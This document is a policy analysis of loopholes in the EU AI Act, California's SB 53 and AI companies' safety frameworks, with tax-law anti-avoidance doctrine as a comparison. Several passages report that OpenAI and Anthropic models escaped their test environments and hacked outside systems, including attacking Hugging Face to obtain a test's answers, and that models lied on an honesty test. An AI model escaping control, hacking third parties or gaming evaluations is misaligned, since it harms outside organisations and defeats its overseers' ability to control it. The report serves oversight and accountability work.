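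LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal note from April of that year, listed the development phase and the research exemption among the Act's unclear points before the incidents that made this exclusion important. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident on 18 September, in which a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

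In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the German think tank cep, Küsters writes that the hack of Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before releasing it. Air accident investigators, by comparison, cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

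The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to AI providers by September. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

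Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office can go further. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews the Act plainly does not cover development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

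The comparison is better at explaining why the EU might want such a rule than at showing that the Act contains one. The Act defines putting a model on the market as supplying it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release or use. The Commission told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. On this reading, a developer that puts a model on the market is also responsible for how it tested the model.

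The lifecycle argument may still fail for a prototype that the developer scraps before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

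The result could depend on the models involved. Article 2(8) covers only testing before release, so it would not protect a test of a model that OpenAI or Anthropic already sold in Europe. The Commission has also acted in at least one case as though the wider reading were correct. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties at that time.

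Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Its sources believe the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach.

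Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic arranged its tests to benefit from Article 2(8). Every responsible developer tests its models before release, and would do so without the exclusion. A reviewer should therefore record the incidents as a disputed reading of the Act, and as a gap if the companies' lawyers are right. A company could later game the exclusion by keeping a powerful model permanently "in testing" while its staff relied on it for ordinary work.

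### Models that never leave the company

Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. A company might use a model internally for much longer, or forever, particularly if the model speeds up the company's research. Some risks don't depend on a public release. For example, a model with access to the company's computers could sabotage the company's work or escape.

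The Act covers a general-purpose model once a provider places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as an interface and tools, the Act also applies when a company puts the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

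Suppose a Californian developer gives its engineers, some of them in Dublin, a coding agent built on a new model. On the plainest reading of the AI Act, the agent is a system in service in the EU but the model inside it is not on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, would not apply. Pistillo argues that they do apply, because Recital 97 says that a provider's own model should count as placed on the market once the provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. Excluding such models would also be odd, because the Act would then cover a weak internal tool but not the developer's most capable internal model.

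The same recital makes an exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exception looks hard to claim if the Dublin engineers use the agent to write the code of the company's public chatbot. A developer that uses a model only to search for better training methods has a stronger claim, since no current product depends on the work. Yet many researchers worry most about this use, in which AI helps build more capable AI with little human supervision.

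Pistillo's argument also has a legal weakness. Pistillo rejects Recital 109, which appears to widen the research exemption, on the principle that a recital cannot override an article. A company could reject Recital 97 on the same principle, because Article 2(1)(a), which brings general-purpose models within the Act's scope, mentions "putting into service" only for systems. Pistillo treats the whole matter as open, and no court has settled it.

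The developer could try to avoid the dispute by giving the agent only to staff outside Europe. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so sharing the agent's research results with the Dublin office might bring the system back within scope. A company that kept both the agent and its results in California would probably stay outside the Act until it released a product.

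California's SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their safety frameworks and to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A company therefore can't escape the law by keeping a frontier model in-house, though it avoids the report required on release. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others identifies AI that fully automates AI research as a new challenge that California will have to respond to.

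### Staying out of the European market

A company that withholds a product from the EU is usually complying with the law rather than exploiting a loophole. EU legislators set conditions for entering the market, and a company may decide that meeting them costs too much. It then gives up the European revenue, and Europeans avoid most of the risks that the Act addresses. Legislators may still regret that the rule keeps some products out.

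A company's conduct becomes suspect when it keeps its European customers and moves only its AI abroad. Suppose an insurer in London uses AI to score claims from customers in Lyon. A clerk in London reads each score, makes the formal decision and sends it to France. Yew and colleagues call this a human wrapper, because the insurer can argue that only the clerk's decision, not the AI's output, reaches the EU. They also describe a technical version, in which AI models abroad label the sounds and images in a video and a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one before sending it to Europe.

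The drafters partly anticipated this. To prevent circumvention, Recital 22 applies the Act to foreign companies that intend their systems' output to be used in the EU. The insurer's argument would be weak if the clerk accepted nearly every score, because the output would then determine what happened in Lyon. It would be much stronger if the clerk investigated each claim and often disagreed with the score.

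Moving servers to avoid a law is an older tactic. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover its analysis of faces in photographs because the analysis ran on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had uploaded the photographs from an Illinois internet address. A developer might similarly train a model outside Europe to escape EU copyright law. Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether that would work, but under Recital 106, any provider that enters the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever it trained its model.

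The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, grants no rights to people who live in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. A company based in Texas could therefore build a service on Llama 4 and offer it in Paris, but a company based in Paris could not build the same service.

Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly and unequivocally bars its model from the EU market, including as part of other products, whoever brings a product containing the model into the EU becomes the model's provider. Meta's terms probably don't meet this test because they expressly let Europeans use such products, so Meta might remain the provider.

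Meta's motive is also unclear. When it first withheld such models from Europe in 2024, it blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and its main dispute with European regulators then was over training on personal data. A reviewer can check whether another company really excludes Europe by looking for European invoices, advertising in European languages and many users with European internet addresses.

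| Exemption or limit | Purpose | Escape route | Existing safeguard | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source release | Encourage sharing and innovation | Call a restricted model open | Guidelines on licences and payment; no relief for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Llama 3.1's limit on users, though not as a claim to the exemption |
| Scientific research | Keep product rules out of science | Label product work as research, or let research leak into products | "Sole purpose" wording; Recital 25 | None documented under the Act |
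| Testing before release | Find faults before the public is exposed | Keep a model "in testing" while staff rely on it | Exclusion of real-world testing; lifecycle duties, whose reach lawyers dispute | OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, a disputed reading with no sign of intent |
| Internal use | Leave purely internal tools alone | Use the strongest model in-house and never release it | Recital 97, if courts accept it; SB 53's summaries on internal use | None shown; GPT-4's six months in-house were ordinary development |
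| Products outside the EU | Limit the Act to the EU market | Keep European customers and move the AI abroad | Coverage of output used in the EU; Recital 22 | None shown under the Act; Google's server argument failed to end the Illinois case |

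## Testing company safety frameworks

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they, rather than legislators, decide which exceptions to include. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires certain safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical".

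### Six clauses to look for

When a capability threshold is vague, a company can argue that its model has not crossed it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High capability in self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every researcher at the company "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. To avoid this trigger, a company could point to anything such an engineer still does better than the model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many aspects missing or under-specified. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, though the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades longer to write their rules.

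Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that the existing ones applied and later added that it had run further safety tests, according to Gallagher's article on the group's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A difference of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial, but Google's promise sets no numerical threshold for a material increase.

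A precise threshold doesn't help much if the company can choose which models it covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and that the company said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

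Some safeguards apply only if a model meets two conditions, so a company can avoid them by denying whichever condition is harder to test. Even an honest company will miss more cases than if only one condition were required. If a model meets both conditions and each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting its condition, the safeguards start only 64 percent of the time, assuming the tests fail independently.

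A clause about competitors lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The argument for it is that the danger already exists, so one more model adds little to it. But if five companies reason this way in turn, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total increase becomes large.

Companies can also amend a framework, even just before a release. Since SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change, a company could drop a safeguard on 31 May, release the model on 1 June and publish the change on 30 June. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the release with a framework that no longer applied.

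All these clauses are easier to exploit if the company alone judges whether it has complied. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses each model's capabilities and safeguards, and senior executives can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. Outside testers take part only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

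Finally, a company may publish two frameworks, a detailed one that it follows voluntarily and a thinner one to satisfy the law. It can then advertise the detailed one but have to defend only the thinner one in court. A company can also have honest reasons for publishing two. OpenAI's voluntary framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, while SB 53 starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the voluntary framework alone would not cover everything the law does. A company would also probably weaken its detailed framework if every promise in it became enforceable.

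### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without a safeguard that this level requires. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks.

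The disputed rule is one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. The row gives the capability threshold, then the associated risk, then the safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had no definitive evidence of High cybersecurity capability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High.

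Under the safeguards column for that level, OpenAI must secure the model against theft, prevent misuse by outside users, and contribute to better cyberdefence. It must also have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model working against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging their research. This entry does not mention autonomy.

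The risk column mentions it once, after describing how attackers could automate their work. It says that a model able to bypass OpenAI's own controls could undermine the company's other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. In effect, OpenAI applied a condition from the risk column to the safeguards column.

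Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He accused OpenAI of calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

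The wording of the rule favours OpenAI's critics. The safeguards column includes the condition "for large-scale internal deployment", which shows that the drafters stated a condition there when they wanted one. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI can satisfy the requirement by reporting evidence that a model lacks autonomy, but can't skip the requirement for that reason. OpenAI's reading does have some basis in the rule's purpose. Safeguards exist to reduce the associated risk, and if that risk requires autonomy, a model without autonomy does not pose it.

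A LessWrong post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also tentatively supports the critics' reading. Written before anyone had a stake in this model, it said the rule "probably" requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at the High level.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to decide whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this and had relied on proxies. The evidence was mixed. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, the model solved none of the harder multi-stage attack scenarios. But OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

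OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It took the opposite approach to autonomy, for which it had no good test, and treated the lack of evidence as enough reason to go without the safeguard. OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

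California's attorney general, who would have to bring a case under SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time.

### The "Critical" level

In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, now argued that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review but did not respond to specific questions about the level.

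A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models at Critical, but he acknowledged that "all severity levels" was open to dispute. The models had used zero-day exploits, but perhaps not the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. If a model must demonstrate exploits at every severity level, a few successful attacks cannot prove that it meets this criterion.

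A model can also qualify, regardless of severity, if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. This criterion fits the incident better, since the models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative to get the answers to a test. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was novel or the target hardened, because both words are as vague as "mid-career" and the company decides what they mean.

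The incident also undermined the defence OpenAI had used in February. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High. So even on OpenAI's own reading, the misalignment safeguards seemed to apply. Johnston asked where they were. One possible answer is that the rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and a safety test is arguably not a deployment. If so, the framework did not require these safeguards for the test in which the accident happened. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered all other uses of models with tools.

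On 7 August OpenAI determined that a new model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also paused many other tasks involving Astra, but continued training and testing that met new security rules.

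Whether this satisfied the promise to "halt further development" depends on the word "specified". OpenAI had to halt only until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so it could resume development once it had written the standard, even if it had not yet put all of it into practice. It had begun to define stricter security rules after the July incident, and may have considered those sufficient. The August post calls them the "strictest level" of security but does not identify them as the Critical standard.

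OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after its finding about Astra, OpenAI was still planning the update, which it said would bring its new safeguards together and cover training as well as deployment. OpenAI released Astra in early September with the Critical designation and extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. The changes announced in August mostly tighten the rules, but a reviewer should still compare any new text with the old one clause by clause, because a company can add safeguards in one place and remove a trigger in another.

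### The framework written for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as the framework SB 53 requires and as a summary of the one required by the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In February, the critics had treated a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of SB 53. OpenAI could now answer that the law binds it only to the newer document.

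In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that document as well. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes risk tiers from one to three for most of these categories. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra assign no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations and stressed the missing assessment of loss of control, a danger the July incident had illustrated.

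OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and that the newer document shows how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This does not explain why the tiers are missing.

OpenAI has a better defence in the framework's text than the one it gave in its statement. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promises to document its results in a model report and to publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but it never expressly promises to publish a tier number. For cyber offence, readers can infer tier 3 from Astra's designation, because tier 3 uses almost the same words as the Critical level.

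Readers cannot do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has only a narrower category, on self-improvement. The complaint is strongest here. OpenAI wrote that it reviews the tiers in every category before it accepts a risk, so it should have a result for loss of control or a reason for having none. SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a frontier model. A reader who finds no such summary cannot tell whether OpenAI did the assessment.

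A legal duty can make a company address a risk again without adding much protection, as OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. The company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion did not fit the new criteria. OpenAI brought manipulation back in its 2026 document, but it gives no tiers for it and writes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

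Anthropic also has two documents, the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is binding under SB 53. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published the compliance framework just before the law took effect, and describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it would make companies explain how they manage risk. If Gallagher's description is right, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic follows the compliance framework without learning whether it keeps the promises in its voluntary policy.

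California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-November Bonta sued the company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also calls the company a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A nuisance claim concerns harm to the public, so it does not depend on what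 "in conjunction with" means in a company's table.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

OpenAI mostly argued about what its wording meant, whereas Anthropic changed its wording and published a dated record of the changes. The list below combines that record (Anthropic, 2026) with *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
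|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widens the exception; extends the interval between evaluations to six months |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the threshold for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that the next security standard must stop |
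| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

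In 2023 Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The exception was narrow and applied, for example, if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 the exception applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have tried to persuade the US government to act. In a close race between several companies, that condition could easily be met in an ordinary year. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were conditional in principle, although many people believed the pause was binding and Anthropic failed to correct them.

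Anthropic revised some of its rules around the time they were about to affect its decisions. When it published version 2.0 of its framework, it disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old three-month interval, and it lengthened the interval to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, it narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, and activated safeguards at that level. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

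Under the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. In version 3.0, Anthropic only recommends that the industry make a similar argument. The timing of this change looks convenient for Anthropic, but the company had published its own doubts and voluntarily released a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That report did some of what the affirmative case was meant to do.

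In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) justified version 3.0 on the grounds that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a company acting alone might find the strongest safeguards impossible. The company said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

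Anthropic also worried about the policy's incentives. Crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is insider testimony that a strict trigger tends to bias the judgement of the company it binds. It also supports a remedy Anthropic did not choose, which is to keep the trigger but let someone else decide when a model has met it.

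Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they value the risk reports, which also cover some internal models. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

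In July, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to restore the pause commitment and replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Anthropic openly abandoned the old commitment in Version 3.0, so that version is not itself a loophole. A loophole would have kept the commitment's wording while defeating its purpose. The wider exception of 2024 was closer to that, because it would have let Anthropic keep advertising a pause while having a ready excuse not to carry it out.

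### How other companies treat competitors and amendments

OpenAI's clause on competitors has more conditions than Anthropic's old exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The duty to announce is the most useful condition, since outsiders can check it. The requirement to stay more protective is weaker, because a single monthly check would meet it if the other developer had no monitoring.

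Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is broader. The company warned that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The framework does not require it to confirm a particular release or stay ahead of a particular rival.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor's model already enables the same scenario, Meta can argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. Because this comparison is part of the threshold, Meta would not need to amend the framework or announce anything, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's release had changed the result.

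Gallagher reports that the first version of xAI's framework, in February 2025, was largely placeholders, and that the fuller one came six months after the company's own deadline. After the coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49 percent, just under its limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the limit applies to lying. A score so near the limit is a reason to ask how xAI ran the test, but it doesn't prove that xAI tuned the model to pass.

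All four companies can change their frameworks, and OpenAI calls its voluntary one "a living document". SB 53's 30-day rule applies to every large developer's binding framework. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its binding framework, and material updates go to a board committee for oversight. The company decides which updates are material, though the attorney general may disagree.

### Comparing a framework with a release, date by date

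A reviewer can check a release against a framework with public documents and a calendar:

1. Save a dated copy of every version of the company's voluntary and binding frameworks, including footnotes and change logs. Anthropic made its May 2025 change to the security standard in a footnote.
2. Write down when the company assessed the model's capabilities, began to use it internally and released it. Find the version in force on each date.
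3. Copy the safeguards that this version requires at the model's capability level, with every condition attached to them.
4. Look for each safeguard in the system card. Mark whether the company reports it, denies that it applies or does not mention it.
5. For each denial, find out when the company first published the interpretation it relies on. OpenAI published its reading of "in conjunction with" on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, almost ten months after the framework.
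6. Check whether the company had a reliable test for any condition that it says the model did not meet.
7. Compare the version in force with the ones before and after it. Mark any change to a threshold or safeguard that the model was close to triggering, and copy the company's reason for it.
8. Repeat the comparison at least 30 days after the release, when SB 53's deadline for publishing any earlier change has passed.

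## Anti-avoidance tools from tax law

Reviewers will miss some loopholes, and companies may find them only after a rule takes effect. Tax law has the longest experience with this problem, largely because taxpayers and tax authorities can both measure a loophole's value in money. A taxpayer can calculate the savings, and an adviser who finds a loophole can sell it to hundreds of clients. The tax authority sees the lost revenue and responds. By 2003 the accounting firm KPMG had more than 500 "active tax products" to offer, according to *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

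### The life of a tax shelter

One of those products was BLIPS, which KPMG sold from about October 1999 to October 2000. It created a loss on paper that a client could set against a real gain. The report gives the sums for a client with a gain of $20 million:

1. The client sets up a shell company and puts in $1.4 million.
2. A bank lends the company $50 million at 16 percent interest, about twice the market rate. In return for the high rate, the bank pays another $20 million up front, called a "loan premium".
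3. The company puts all $71.4 million into a partnership with affiliates of an investment firm, and the partnership takes over the debt.
4. A side contract with the bank brings the interest back down to the market rate. The partnership converts most of the money into euros, with a contract to convert it back within 60 days, and makes a few small currency bets. It must keep enough cash or liquid securities to repay the bank in full.
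5. After 60 to 180 days, the company leaves the partnership, which repays the bank the whole $70 million.
6. The client claims a tax loss of about $21.4 million.

The claim depends on how US law measures a partner's investment, which is what the partner put in minus any debt the partnership took over. The client subtracted the $50 million loan but not the $20 million premium, arguing that the premium was not a debt. But the partnership had to pay the premium back as a "prepayment penalty", so the client's real cost was roughly the $1.4 million.

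KPMG sold BLIPS to 186 people for about $53 million in fees, or $285,000 each. These clients claimed $4.4 billion in losses. The 169 with recorded figures reduced federal tax revenue by $1.4 billion, or about $8 million each.

In August 2000, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) declared such transactions abusive and ordered promoters to keep lists of their investors (IRS 2004). KPMG stopped selling BLIPS about two months later. The government also closed the gap in the partnership rules with regulations that applied retroactively to October 1999 (IRS 2003).

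The IRS took longer to collect the money. It investigated 36 promoters to obtain their client lists, and in May 2004 it offered investors a settlement. Those who accepted had to give up the entire loss they had claimed. They also had to pay a penalty of 10 or 20 percent unless they had already disclosed the transaction. By August 2005 the IRS had collected more than $3.7 billion from users of BLIPS and related shelters, according to its *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). KPMG admitted fraud that month and agreed to pay $456 million, including $228 million for taxes the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had withheld documents until the time limit ran out.

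KPMG presented BLIPS as lawful avoidance but admitted that its opinion letters contained false claims about why clients entered the transactions. Prosecutors also alleged that the loans were shams. On those facts, BLIPS was evasion, although its design started from a real gap in the partnership rules.

BLIPS belonged to a family of shelters known as Son of Boss. KPMG was selling it by October 1999, having developed it to replace a product called OPIS, which had itself replaced one called FLIP. IRS officials believed that promoters invented Son of Boss to get around a December 1999 notice against an earlier shelter called Boss, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006). The notice can't be the whole explanation, since BLIPS was already on sale. But an authority that bans schemes one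 at a time will always be behind promoters who keep replacing them.

### Looking past the form

Courts developed broader tools, including the doctrine of substance over form, under which tax depends on what actually happened, whatever the documents call it. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares. If the company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she moved the shares into a new company, dissolved it within a week, took the shares and called the transaction a corporate reorganisation, which was tax-free. She had met the statute's literal definition of a reorganisation, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose.

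Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court treats a series of linked steps as one. American courts use three tests, and a link under any of them may be enough:

- the parties were bound from the start to take the later steps
- they intended all the steps to produce one end result
- the steps would have been pointless without each other

In *Minnesota Tea Co. v. Helvering* (1938), a company could receive cash tax-free only if it passed the cash on to its shareholders, but it wanted to use the cash to pay its creditors. It gave the cash to shareholders who had agreed to pay the creditors. The Supreme Court taxed the company as though it had paid the creditors itself.

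Congress put a third doctrine, economic substance, into the tax code in 2010 as section 7701(o). If the doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that tax. A taxpayer who fails either test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20 percent, or 40 percent if the transaction was not disclosed. BLIPS would probably fail both tests. Sancilio (2016) found that the new definition fits poorly with the step-transaction tests and proposed that courts apply economic substance first, with the step-transaction doctrine as a backstop.

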